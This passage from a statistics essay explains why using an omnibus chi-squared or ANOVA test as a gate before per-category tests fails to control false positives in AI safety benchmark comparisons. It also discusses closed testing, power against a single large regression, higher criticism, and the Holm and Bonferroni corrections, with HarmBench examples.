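This guarantee holds for any number of categories, any dependence between the tests, and any follow-up tests. If an analyst waited for a significant omnibus result and then picked the "significant" categories by flipping coins, the family-wise error rate under the global null would still be at most 5%, because the guarantee comes entirely from the omnibus test.

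The guarantee also limits how many reports contain any error, regardless of how many errors each one contains. Frane (2019), in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*, gives the example of 100 studies, five of which contain errors. The family-wise error rate is 5% whether those five contain one error each or ten. If many gated reports compare two identical models on 44 categories, about one report in 20 will get past the gate, and those that do will contain more than two false positives on average.

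Weak control is more useful the more often the global null is true. The global null is plausible when someone tests the same model twice, or before and after a change that should not affect its behaviour, but implausible for two models from different developers, because their violation rates would have to match in all 12 or all 44 categories. In a mailing-list post collected in East Carolina University's *Pairwise Comparisons*, the crop scientist Hans-Peter Piepho wrote that, in his opinion, the global null is usually false.

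### One real difference opens the gate for every category

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard against cybercrime requests to a model. The update cuts the violation rate for cybercrime from 13% to 5% and changes nothing else. An evaluator compares the old and new versions on 12 categories with 1,000 prompts each, as in AILuminate.

The cybercrime gap alone makes the summed chi-squared test significant more than 99% of the time. This is a correct result, since the versions do differ. But the evaluator then tests the other 11 categories at the 0.05 threshold, and in each of them the null hypothesis is true. The gate has already opened, so it does nothing to limit false positives there. With $K$ categories, of which one differs by enough to open the gate every time, and independent tests, the family-wise error rate is

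$$\text{FWER} = 1 - 0.95^{K-1}$$

For 12 categories, this chance is 43%. False positives are equally likely in either direction, so the evaluator has a 24% chance of reporting that the update made the model worse in some category where it had no effect.

| Categories | Global null, no gate | Global null, with gate | One large real difference, with or without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | at most 5% | 5% |
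| 3 | 14% | at most 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | at most 5% | 23% |
| 12 | 46% | at most 5% | 43% |
| 44 | 90% | at most 5% | 89% |

The rate falls from 46% to 43% because one fewer category can produce a false positive, not because of the gate. An evaluator who never runs an omnibus test would see the same drop.

A smaller real difference makes the omnibus test significant less often, so the test still gives some protection. If it is significant half the time, the false positive rate for 12 categories is at least half of 43%, or about 22%. The rate will be somewhat higher because a chance gap in another category also raises the omnibus statistic, which makes a significant omnibus result more likely when there is a false positive.

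More real differences reduce the problem. If $m$ of the $K$ categories differ and the gate always opens, the exponent becomes $K - m$. With six real differences among 12 categories the rate is 26%, and with 11 it is back to 5%. So the gate performs worst when there is exactly one large difference, the pattern that a targeted safety fix or a single serious regression would produce.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If they are correlated, for example because a shared judge model's errors affect several categories at once, the family-wise error rate will be lower, but the expected number of false positives will be the same.

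### Pairwise comparisons and Hayter's maximum

Fisher designed the gate for comparisons between pairs of groups, such as varieties of wheat. In a safety report, the groups could be models, each with one overall score. The gate fails here too, although the error rates differ because some pairs share a model.

According to SAS's software manual *The GLM Procedure*, the idea that requiring a significant F-test before running pairwise t-tests holds the family-wise error rate at 5% is "false if there are more than three means". The manual gives an example with ten means, where nine are equal and the tenth is so far away that the F-test is almost always significant. The nine equal means form 36 pairs, and each pair's t-test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Treating the tests as independent gives an upper limit of 84% on the family-wise error rate ($1 - 0.95^{36}$).

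The real rate is lower than 84%, because pairs that share a group tend to give false positives together. In 1986, the statistician A. J. Hayter worked out the exact maximum. For groups of equal size, it can be derived as follows:

1. The worst case is the one in the SAS example, with one group far from the rest and the other $k-1$ equal. The gate then always opens.
2. Among the $k-1$ equal groups, at least one pair is significant exactly when the highest and lowest sample means are significantly different, since no other pair is further apart.
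3. Fisher's procedure declares two means different if their gap is at least $t\sqrt{2}$ times the standard error of one mean, where $t$ is the cut-off from the t-distribution.
4. The gap between the highest and lowest of $k-1$ means, divided by that standard error, has a known distribution called the studentized range. Let $Q_{k-1,\nu}$ be a variable with this distribution, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom for the variance within groups.

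The maximum family-wise error rate is therefore

$$\text{FWER}_{\max} = P\left(Q_{k-1,\nu} \ge \sqrt{2}\; t_{0.025,\nu}\right)$$

In large samples $t$ is 1.96, so the cut-off for $Q$ is 2.77. The formula then gives these values:

| Groups | Pairs | All groups equal, no gate | One group far from the rest, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 37% | 29% |
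| 10 | 45 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 190 | 92% | 90% |

The 20% for four groups without a gate is close to the 19.2% from the simulation of four equally good models. For the ten means in the SAS example, the true maximum is 57%, which is well below 84% but still more than ten times the nominal rate. If Contreras had used the analysis of variance as a gate for all 190 pairs in the comparison of 20 commercial models, the chance of at least one false difference could have reached about 90%.

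Other arrangements of six groups produce a lower family-wise error rate than a single outlier does. If the groups form two clusters of three, with equal means inside each cluster, the rate is 23%. With three clusters of two, it is 14%. In the East Carolina collection, the psychologist T. A. Ryan gives a similar example for a related method, the Newman-Keuls test, which has a family-wise error rate of 23% when ten groups form five pairs with equal means inside each pair.

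*Multiple Comparisons*, a University of Queensland textbook chapter, overstates the gate's benefit by comparing Hayter's figure of about 29% for six groups with 53.67% for 15 ungated tests. The 53.67% assumes that the tests are independent, which they can't be with only six groups. The correct figure for ungated tests of six equal groups is 37%.

The chapter's example is a trial of six treatments on potatoes, with six plots per treatment. The F-test is highly significant (F = 13.63, p < 0.001), and 11 of the 15 pairs differ by more than the least significant difference of 71.1 pounds. Seven of these pairs have p-values of 0.002 or less. The other four have p-values between 0.012 and 0.046 and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The F-test's tiny p-value does not help us judge those four, because the seven large differences are enough to explain it.

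### The principle of closed testing

The gate fails because it tests only the joint hypothesis that no category differs. If one category really differs, that hypothesis is false and rejecting it is correct. The gate never separately tests the joint hypothesis for the categories that do not differ, which is the one that matters.

The analyst does not know which categories those are, so a safe procedure has to test every combination they could form. This is the idea of closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. Each combination is a null hypothesis that holds only if all its members are true. For example, the combination of privacy and hate is the hypothesis that two models have equal violation rates in both categories. The procedure rejects a single hypothesis only if tests at the 5% level reject it and every combination that contains it.

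The proof of strong control, as Shaffer gives it, resembles the one for the gate:

1. Take all the null hypotheses that are in fact true, whichever they are, and call their combination $T$. It is true as well.
2. A false finding means rejecting some member of $T$.
3. The rule does not allow this unless the test of $T$ itself is significant.
4. Since $T$ is true, its test is significant at most 5% of the time.

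So the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, even though every test uses the ordinary threshold. Under the global null, $T$ contains every hypothesis and the test of $T$ is the omnibus test, so the earlier proof of weak control is a special case of this one.

The analyst can choose any valid test for each combination, as long as the choice does not depend on the data. *Comparing three groups* (Goeman and Solari, 2021) cites the more general result that any procedure with strong control is either equivalent to a closed testing procedure or inferior to one that rejects everything it rejects and sometimes more. Closed testing is therefore a good way to check whether a shortcut is valid. If the shortcut skips a combination that could be the true one, and no other test in the procedure covers it, strong control is not guaranteed.

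Shaffer applies the rule to four groups. To conclude that groups 1 and 2 differ, the analyst must first reject four larger hypotheses: that all four groups are equal, that 1, 2 and 3 are equal, that 1, 2 and 4 are equal, and that 1 equals 2 while 3 equals 4. Fisher's procedure tests only the first before testing the pair. If groups 1, 2 and 3 are equal and group 4 is far from them, the second hypothesis is true, and failing to test it produces the 12% in the table above.

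### Why the gate is exact for three groups

With three groups, Fisher's procedure is a closed testing procedure, so it has strong control of the familywise error rate. If group 1 equals group 2 and group 2 equals group 3, then group 1 equals group 3, so any two of the three pairwise hypotheses together imply that all three groups are equal. The only combination to test is therefore the global null, which the omnibus test covers.

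Frane gets to the same result by going through the possible cases:

- All three groups are equal. This is the global null, and weak control is enough.
- Two groups are equal and the third differs. Only one pairwise hypothesis is true, so there is only one test that could give a false positive, and it has a 5% error rate.
- All three groups differ, so no false positive is possible.

Frane also ran a million simulations for each of 45 combinations of group size, distribution and group means. The highest family-wise error rate for the gated procedure was 5.0%. With normal data and one group that differed from the other two, the rate was 4.1% with five observations per group and 5.0% with 1,000. Larger groups made the F-test more likely to detect the real difference, so the procedure went on to the pairwise tests more often. Once it always did, the error rate stopped rising, because only one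 null hypothesis was true, the one comparing the two groups with equal means.

Goeman and Solari (2020) point out in their preprint that the argument depends on logic, not on the analysis of variance, so it applies equally to three proportions, with a chi-squared test on the full table as the gate and a chi-squared test for each pair. They also give a simple rule for reporting adjusted p-values, which is to use the larger of the pairwise p-value and the omnibus p-value.

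In HarmBench's miscellaneous category, for example, the version with no safety principles complied with 5 of 22 requests, and VA and SA each complied with none. An exact omnibus test of all three versions gives p = 0.009, so pairwise tests are allowed. Comparing VA and SA separately with the version with no safety principles gives p = 0.048 each time. Both differences count as significant, and the family-wise error rate for this category is at most 5%.

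That guarantee covers one category at a time. Del Pinal and colleagues compared the same three versions in six categories. If the versions do not differ anywhere and each category has its own omnibus test, each category has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across the whole table is up to 26%.

Statisticians often avoid recommending the method even for three groups. Frane suspects they are reacting to its long misuse with more than three, where researchers believed the F-test still protected them.

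### Why the exception fails for three categories

The three-group exception is easy to misapply to safety reports, because three harm categories can be mistaken for three groups. The gate works if an analyst compares one model's violation rates in cybercrime, privacy and hate with each other, since the categories are then the groups, but not if the analyst compares model A with model B separately in each category.

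In the second case, the hypotheses are that models A and B have equal rates in cybercrime, in privacy and in hate. Any two of these can be true while the third is false. For example, the models can have equal rates in privacy and hate but differ in cybercrime. With pairwise comparisons of three groups, if two of the hypotheses are true, the third must be too.

Closed testing for the three categories involves seven hypotheses: one for each category, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The gate tests the hypothesis for all three and then the single categories, skipping the pairs. If only cybercrime differs, the joint null hypothesis for privacy and hate is true but never tested, and the family-wise error rate rises to $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%.

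With two categories, the gate tests all three possible hypotheses, first for both categories together and then for each one. So when two models are compared across separate categories, the gate has strong control of the familywise error rate only with two categories. Even at AIR-Bench's coarsest level, which has four categories, the error rate could be 14%.

Goeman and Solari's preprint gives another way to see the difference. After the first rejection, an analyst can assume it was correct, because if it was wrong, there is already a false positive and further ones do not add to the family-wise error rate. With three groups, if one difference is real, at most one null hypothesis is true, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. With $K$ separate categories, up to $K - 1$ null hypotheses can still be true.

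There are $2^K - 1$ combinations of $K$ categories, including the single categories. For 12 categories this is 4,095, of which the gate and its follow-up tests cover 13. For 44 categories it is about 17.6 trillion. Shortcuts give the same answer without running every test, and methods such as Holm's correction depend on them.

HarmBench has few enough categories to test every combination. Five categories had at least one violation, which makes 31 combinations, and the summed chi-squared test can test each one with one degree of freedom per category. Sixteen of the combinations include cybercrime. The least significant of these is cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and chemical/biological weapons, with a statistic of 10.07 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.039). All 16 are therefore significant, and the analyst can report the cybercrime difference with strong control.

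Illegal activities has p = 0.029 on its own, but it fails closed testing. Adding chemical/biological weapons, where VA and SA had two violations each, leaves the statistic at 4.80 but raises the degrees of freedom to 2, so p rises to 0.09. For all four categories other than cybercrime, p is 0.21. An analyst who relies on the gate would therefore report differences in both cybercrime and illegal activities, while one who uses closed testing would report only cybercrime.

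The calculation is approximate because several of the counts are small. Fisher's exact test leads to the same conclusion about illegal activities, with p = 0.062 for that category alone. The cybercrime result is fragile despite its individual p-value of 0.003. If the analyst also counted a degree of freedom for the empty miscellaneous category, the largest of the p-values would be 0.073, and the procedure would no longer reject the null hypothesis for cybercrime. Testing combinations with a summed statistic is a poor way to detect a difference confined to one category, and other follow-up tests do better here.

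### Hidden multiplicity in analysis of variance

The same failure affects a method that many researchers do not think of as multiple testing. A multiway analysis of variance examines two or more factors at once. With two factors, such as speed pressure and age in a study of response times, the standard output includes a test for each factor and a third for their interaction. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues point out in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA* (2014) that a researcher who has no specific prediction and will report whichever effect is significant is testing a family of three hypotheses.

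If none of the effects exists, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With three factors there are seven tests and the chance rises to about 30%, and with four factors there are 15 tests and it rises to about 54%. The true chances are slightly lower because all the F-tests in one analysis share an estimate of the within-group variance. A researcher who predicted one effect in advance and tests only that effect does not have this problem.

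Cramer and colleagues checked all 819 papers that six leading psychology journals published in 2010 to see how often psychologists correct for multiple testing. Almost half used a multiway analysis of variance, and about 1% of those, around four papers, made any correction.

The few that did all used an omnibus F-test, which pools all the main effects and interactions into one statistic, and looked at single effects only if that test was significant. Cramer and colleagues list this among the possible remedies but warn that it gives only weak protection. If one factor in a three-factor study has a strong effect, the omnibus test will probably be significant because of that factor. It then gives the other six tests no protection, and their joint error rate is about 26%.

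Safety evaluations often have this kind of design. Lyu and colleagues varied their prompts about digital abuse in four ways, so a full analysis of variance for one chatbot would test 15 effects. If the victim's relationship to the abuser had a large effect and nothing else mattered, the other 14 null hypotheses would be true, and testing them would give a 51% chance of at least one false positive.

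In an analysis with model and harm category as its two factors, violation rates nearly always differ between categories. An omnibus test that pools the effects of model, category and their interaction will therefore be significant in almost any benchmark, even if the models are identical. The tests of the model effect and the interaction then have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the omnibus test does not protect the comparison of models even in that case.

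## How an omnibus test can miss a serious failure in one category

An omnibus test used as a gatekeeper can let false findings through, but it can also miss real differences. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference exists. Omnibus tests have good power to detect small differences across many categories but poor power to detect a large difference in only one. In safety work, that large difference is often what an evaluator most needs to catch.

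### One large regression among 40 categories

Suppose an evaluator compares an old and a new version of a model on 40 categories, with 100 prompts per version in each. The violation rate in one category has risen from 2% to 20%, and nothing else has changed. That category adds 2 × 100 × 18² / (22 × 178) = 16.5 to the summed chi-squared statistic. The square root of 16.5 is 4.07, so the two rates differ by about four standard errors.

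With 40 degrees of freedom, the sum needs to exceed 55.8 to be significant. When some categories differ, it approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which has a second parameter called the noncentrality, $\lambda$. If category $j$ has a true gap of $\delta_j$ standard errors, then

$$\lambda = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \delta_j^2, \qquad \text{mean} = K + \lambda, \qquad \text{variance} = 2(K + 2\lambda)$$

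Here $\lambda$ is 16.5, so the mean is 56.5, barely above the cut-off. The omnibus test therefore detects the regression only about 50% of the time.

The alternative is to test each category separately with a Bonferroni correction. Each category must then reach p < 0.00125, which takes an observed gap of at least 3.23 standard errors. Since the true gap is 4.07, this happens about 80% of the time. (The normal approximation is slightly pessimistic here. Adding up the exact probabilities of all possible counts gives 82% with Fisher's exact test.)

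The regression contributes the same 16.5 however many categories there are, but every extra category adds noise to the sum. Bonferroni's threshold also gets stricter as categories are added, but the loss of power is much slower:

| Categories | Power of the summed chi-squared test | Power of the Bonferroni-corrected single test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 89% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 30% | 72% |
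| 314 | 16% | 61% |

To have 80% power with 40 categories, the omnibus test would need the violation rate to rise from 2% to about 29%.

When the omnibus test is the gate, the whole procedure also detects this regression at most half the time. The Bonferroni tests detect it more often and also strongly control the familywise error rate. Putting the gate in front of them would only lower their power.

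Schappacher-Tilp and Tilp (2026), in *Fit one model, report one number*, found a similar loss in simulated training studies. The studies compared three exercise programmes at seven time points, so the overall test had 12 degrees of freedom. A comparison named in advance detected the real effect in 79% of 3,000 simulations, while the overall test detected it in 40%. The noncentral chi-squared distribution predicts nearly the same drop, from 79% to 38%, so the result is not specific to their setting.

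### A small shift in every category

The ranking reverses when the difference is spread across the categories. Suppose the new version is worse by one standard error in every category, which on 100 prompts is about a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4.5%. Then $\lambda$ is 40, the mean of the sum is 80, and the omnibus test is significant about 95% of the time.

Testing each category separately often misses small gaps. A category with a true gap of one standard error passes the Bonferroni threshold only 1.3% of the time, so even with 40 such categories, the chance of detecting at least one is 41%.

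The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test does even better than the summed test when all the shifts point the same way, but not when they cancel out. In the table, categories stay at 2% unless otherwise stated.

| What changed | Summed chi-squared | Bonferroni | Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category rises from 2% to 20% | 50% | 80% | 28% |
| All 40 rise by one standard error | 95% | 41% | over 99% |
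| 20 rise and 20 fall by one standard error | 95% | 41% | 5% |

Choosing an omnibus test partly means guessing what kind of failure will occur, because an evaluator usually doesn't know in advance. Removing a general safety filter might produce a small shift in every category, while a gap in the training data for one type of request might produce a single large regression.

### The theory of sparse and diffuse differences

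Statisticians call differences sparse when only a few categories differ and diffuse, or dense, when many do. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) works out which tests are best for each. Suppose that $K^{1-\beta}$ of $K$ categories differ, all by the same number of standard errors, where $\beta$ ranges from 0, when every category differs, to 1, when only one does.

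| Sparsity | Number differing, if K = 40 | Test that needs the smallest differences |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ up to 1/2 | about 6 or more | Summed chi-squared or analysis of variance |
| $\beta$ from 1/2 to 3/4 | about 3 to 6 | Higher criticism |
| $\beta$ above 3/4 | 1 or 2 | Max test or higher criticism |

The Max test uses only the largest gap, so it is equivalent to applying a Bonferroni correction to the smallest p-value. If only one of $K$ groups differs, the gap that the chi-squared test can detect grows in proportion to $K^{1/4}$, while the Max test can detect a gap of about $\sqrt{2 \log K}$ standard errors. For 10,000 groups, these gaps are 10 and 4.3 standard errors.

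For 40 groups, however, they are 2.5 and 2.7, which would suggest that the chi-squared test is just as good. The actual gaps needed for 80% power are 5.2 and 4.1. The theory describes what happens as $K$ grows without limit, and the smallest simulation that Arias-Castro and colleagues ran had 10,000 variables. The theory is a good guide to which test suits which pattern, but at 40 categories computing power directly is better. The row boundaries in the table are also rough.

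Higher criticism is less familiar than the other two. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist is proud of having 11 significant results at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that there were 250 tests, so chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is higher than expected:

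$$\text{HC}_{0.05} = \frac{\sqrt{K}\,(\text{fraction significant at } 0.05 - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}$$

A value of 2 or more suggests that the results as a whole are not due to chance alone. With a small shift in all 40 categories, about 6.8 categories would be significant on average, instead of the 2 expected by chance, which gives a value of 3.5. With the single large regression, the average is 2.9 and the value is only 0.7.

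Donoho and Jin's version tries many thresholds instead of only 0.05 and keeps the largest value. If $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, then

$$\text{HC}^* = \max_{i \le \alpha_0 K} \frac{\sqrt{K}\,(i/K - p_{(i)})}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1 - p_{(i)})}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ limits the search to the smaller p-values, for example the lowest half. Because the search includes the smallest p-value on its own, this version can respond to a lone regression. They proved that in very large samples it detects sparse differences whenever any test could, without knowing in advance how many there are or how large.

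In *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, Donoho and Kipnis (2020) adapted higher criticism to data much like a harm-category report, with two sets of counts over the same categories and possible differences in a few unknown ones. Their examples are word counts in texts by different authors and symptom counts in disease surveillance. An exact binomial test in each category checks whether the two counts are consistent with an even split, and higher criticism combines the p-values. It can detect a difference that the smallest p-value alone would miss, when several categories have moderately low p-values but none has an extreme one.

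I would be cautious about using it on 40 categories, though.

Large-sample theory puts the cut-off for HC* near $\sqrt{2 \log \log K}$, which is 1.6 for 40 categories. Under the global null, the smallest p-value alone is enough to put HC* above 1.6 about 20% of the time. According to *ADELLE*, a paper on testing methods in genetics, the large-sample results seem to hold only with about $10^{69}$ or more tests. The cut-off therefore has to come from simulation. In *Using a higher criticism statistic to detect modest effects*, a study of the genetics of rheumatoid arthritis, the statistic exceeded the theoretical threshold but not the 95th percentile of the empirical null distribution.

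Donoho and Jin also recommend a variant for moderate samples that skips p-values below $1/K$, because these make the statistic erratic. With 40 categories, it skips every p-value below 0.025. This would discard most of the evidence for a single large regression, so the variant is unsuitable for a safety gate.

### Combining a sum and a maximum

An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run two omnibus tests and split the 5% between them. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest doing this with the analysis of variance and higher criticism. For 40 categories, a simpler pair is the summed chi-squared test and the Max test, each at 2.5%. Together they detect the single large regression at least 74% of the time and the small shift across all categories at least 92% of the time. These rates are at most 6 and 3 percentage points lower, respectively, than those of the better test for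 each pattern.

Recent work often uses the Cauchy combination instead, which converts each p-value to $\cot(\pi p)$ and averages the results. Small p-values become large positive numbers, so one strong result can dominate the average. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.50 combine to 0.02. But a p-value close to 1 becomes a large negative number and can cancel a strong result from the other test. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) addresses this risk by adding a condition to its guarantee.

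In simulations from *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025), the combined test had high power at every level of sparsity. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) reports that combining tests limits the harm from choosing the wrong one, but generally gives somewhat less power than the test that better suits the data. The calculation for 40 categories agrees with the 2026 result.

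### A significant omnibus test with no significant category

The opposite mismatch, a significant omnibus result with no significant category, is also common. With the small shift in every category, the omnibus test is significant 95% of the time, but at least one category passes the Bonferroni threshold only 41% of the time. More than half of such evaluations would therefore have this mismatch.

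With two categories, the omnibus test is significant if the squared gaps, measured in standard errors, add up to more than 5.99. On a graph with one gap on each axis, its non-significant results form a circle. The Bonferroni tests are significant if either gap exceeds 2.24, so their non-significant results form a square. If both gaps are 2, the point lies outside the circle but inside the square, and only the omnibus test is significant. A gap of 2.3 in one category and 0 in the other lies inside the circle but outside the square, so only the Bonferroni test for the first category is significant. University of Geneva's *Post-hoc paradoxes* (2025), a statistician's note to researchers, uses a similar picture for two correlated outcomes, where the circle becomes an ellipse.

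According to the note, corrections for multiple testing are the most common cause of the mismatch, but it can occur without them. For example, two gaps of 1.8 give a significant sum, although neither reaches the uncorrected threshold of 1.96.

Pairwise comparisons after a significant omnibus test do not always need a correction. Schappacher-Tilp and Tilp (2026), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, give an example with three groups of exercisers. The analysis of variance gives p = 0.045, but the largest difference has p = 0.106 after a Bonferroni correction. They correctly conclude that the omnibus test and the corrected comparisons answer different questions. But with exactly three groups, Fisher's procedure of making uncorrected comparisons after a significant omnibus test already has strong control of the familywise error rate, so the uncorrected p-value of 0.036 would have been enough. The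 procedure does not have this control with 40 separate harm categories, so those comparisons still need a correction.

A closed testing procedure is consonant if rejecting a combination of hypotheses always leads to rejecting at least one of its members. The Max test with a Bonferroni threshold is consonant, but the summed chi-squared test is not. *Weighted Holm Procedures* (2026) proves consonance for versions of the Max test that split the 5% unequally among hypotheses. An evaluator who only wants to name categories should prefer the Max test, because its significant results always identify at least one category.

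A test result can be informative even if it doesn't identify which categories differ. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) shows how to use closed testing to find a lower limit on the number of real differences. The method finds the largest set of categories for which closed testing does not reject the hypothesis that none differ. Subtracting the size of that set from the total number of categories gives the lower limit, with 95% confidence.

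As an artificial example, suppose all 40 categories show a gap of exactly 1.2 standard errors. No category is significant on its own (p = 0.23 each), but the squared gaps sum to 57.6, so the omnibus test is significant (p = 0.035). The test is also significant for every combination of 33 or more categories, but not for combinations of 32. The evaluator can therefore report that at least 8 of the 40 categories differ, but cannot say which. That would be a good reason to collect more prompts in every category, but not to single out the one with the lowest p-value. Arias-Castro and colleagues warn that when differences are moderately sparse, the smallest p-values most often belong to true null hypotheses.

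### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

The theory of sparse testing treats false positives and misses as equally bad. Arias-Castro and colleagues, for example, measure a test by the sum of the two rates. In a category such as biological weapons, a false positive might require some staff time and a second round of testing, while a miss could mean releasing a model that gives dangerous help.

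In a rough calculation for the rise from 2% to 20%, relaxing the threshold in one category from 0.00125 to 0.05 increases power from 80% to 98% and adds about 4.9 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If an update has a 1% chance of causing such a regression, the looser threshold is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet for a category where the harm could be catastrophic, but probably not for mild profanity.

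Extra prompts help more than a looser threshold. With 200 prompts per version in the affected category instead of 100, the Bonferroni test at 0.00125 has 99% power, and its false positive rate does not increase. If an evaluator can add prompts in only a few categories, the most serious ones are the obvious choice.

### Testing grave categories outside the gate

An evaluator can also exempt a few grave categories from the gate and give them their own share of the 5%. The procedure for 40 categories might look like this:

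1. Before testing, list four grave categories and reserve 2% for them, or 0.5% each.
2. Test those four directly, whatever the omnibus result.
3. Use the remaining 3% for the other 36 categories.

The chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 20% in a grave category is then 90%, compared with 80% under an equal Bonferroni split and 50% for an omnibus test of all 40 categories. If the evaluator uses Bonferroni tests for the other 36, their power drops only from 80% to 77%, and the family-wise error rate for all 40 stays at or below 5%. If the evaluator instead tests the 36 individually only after a significant omnibus result, the 2% error limit for the grave categories still holds under all conditions, but the 3% limit for the others holds only when none of the 36 differ.

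The obvious objection to this split is that it invites special pleading. Almost any harm category sounds grave to someone, so an evaluator who has already seen the results could classify the category with p = 0.004 as grave. If the evaluator can choose the four grave categories after seeing the data, any of the 40 with a p-value below 0.005 can go on the list, and the chance of a false finding among the supposedly grave categories rises from 2% to 18% under the global null.

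The evaluator must fix the list of categories, and each category's share of the allowed error rate, before collecting the data. Schappacher-Tilp and Tilp go further in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, arguing that a small number of comparisons chosen in advance need neither an omnibus test nor a routine correction. Their field is exercise physiology, where a study may have two such comparisons. Four uncorrected tests would have a family-wise error rate of up to 19% if independent, so reserving a share for each category is more careful.

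The Geneva note is stricter. It allows researchers to report planned comparisons after a non-significant omnibus test but recommends describing the results without drawing inferences from them. That advice makes sense when the planned comparisons have no error budget of their own. If they have one, the omnibus result doesn't affect whether their error rate is controlled.

Even with a fixed list, a developer that already knows where its model is weak could bias the comparison by leaving those categories off, or by using up the reserved share on categories where it expects no regression. It would be safer if the benchmark's maintainers set the list and every report gave the results for all the listed categories, significant or not.

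## Choosing follow-up tests that control the error rate

Most corrections for multiple testing limit the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test. An evaluator who uses one of these corrections can test the individual categories directly, and requiring a significant omnibus result first usually just reduces power. A few procedures do depend on an omnibus test, and there are also ways to modify ordinary gatekeeping so that the follow-up tests are valid.

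### Bonferroni and Holm for separate categories

The Bonferroni correction for $K$ tests declares a category significant if its p-value is at most $0.05/K$. Holm's method starts at the same threshold and relaxes it after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/K$. If it is larger, stop and report nothing.
3. Otherwise declare that category significant and compare the next p-value with $0.05/(K-1)$, then $0.05/(K-2)$, and so on.
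4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That category and all the later ones are not significant.

Suppose that $m$ of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method reaches the first of them, at least $m$ hypotheses have not been rejected, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m$. The chance that any of the $m$ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. Holm's method also finds everything that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate mentally.

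For the comparison of VA with SA on HarmBench, Pearson's test gives p-values of 0.0026 for cybercrime, 0.029 for illegal activities and 0.31 for harassment. The other three categories show no difference, so their p-values are taken as 1. The p-value for cybercrime is below Holm's first threshold of 0.0083, but the one for illegal activities is above the second threshold of 0.01, so only cybercrime is significant under Holm's method. The adjusted p-value for cybercrime, which can be compared directly with 0.05, is 6 × 0.0026 = 0.016.

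### Choosing the family

The threshold depends on how many tests the analyst counts. Del Pinal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which form three pairs, so the six tests of VA against SA belong to a set of 18. They also tested the three versions' stated beliefs and behaviour in simulated workplaces. In total, their results for Mistral-Large cover 34 categories and scenarios, which makes 102 tests across the three pairs.

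| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold for cybercrime, VA against SA | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA against SA on HarmBench | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.016 |
| All three pairs on HarmBench | 18 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.034 |
| All category and scenario tests | 102 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.15 |

Holm's threshold for the cybercrime result is looser than Bonferroni's in the larger families because other comparisons have smaller p-values and are tested first. There are five of these in the family of 18, where the cybercrime result passes narrowly. Multiplying its published, rounded p-value of 0.003 by 18 gives 0.054, which would suggest that it fails Bonferroni. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0045 for the same counts, which passes in the family of 6 but fails in the family of 18 even with Holm's method.

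A reasonable rule is to include in the family every test that could have produced the claim, though no formula determines which family is right. If the claim is that VA and SA differ on cybercrime, and the analyst would have made the same kind of claim about any other category, the family has six tests. If a paper reports any difference it finds among the three versions, the family has 18 tests. I don't think the family of 102 makes sense here, because the tests of beliefs address a different question from the tests of harmful compliance. The family has to be chosen before the analyst sees the p-values, because an analyst who picks it afterward could get either answer.

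*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), a study of how web search weakens the safety training of AI agents, compares five pairs of experimental conditions in each of eight models. It makes a common compromise by applying Holm's method within each model. Treating all 40 tests as one family would have lowered the threshold for the smallest p-value from 0.01 to 0.00125. Correcting within each model limits the error rate to 5% per model, but the chance of at least one false positive across eight independent models could be as high as 34%. This probably matters little for the main result, because the gap between agents with web access and the control condition has a confidence interval above zero in all eight models.

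### Corrections for pairs of models

When the comparisons are between pairs of models, some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible, and several methods exploit this.

Shaffer's method follows the same steps as Holm's but divides 0.05 by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true. Four models form six pairs. If one pair differs, at most three of the other pairs can be equal, because at most three of the four models can be identical. The divisors are therefore 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, compared with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for Holm's method. When two models are compared in separate categories, every combination of true and false hypotheses is possible, so Shaffer's method is identical to Holm's.

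Tukey's method is for group means, such as average harmfulness scores. With $n$ responses per model, it declares two of $k$ models different if

$$|\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j| \ge q_{k,\nu}\sqrt{\text{MSE}/n}$$

where $q_{k,\nu}$ is the value that the studentized range of $k$ equal means exceeds 5% of the time. If the two most distant means pass this test only 5% of the time when all are equal, no other pair can do worse.

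The Hayter-Fisher method repairs Fisher's procedure with a small change to Tukey's:

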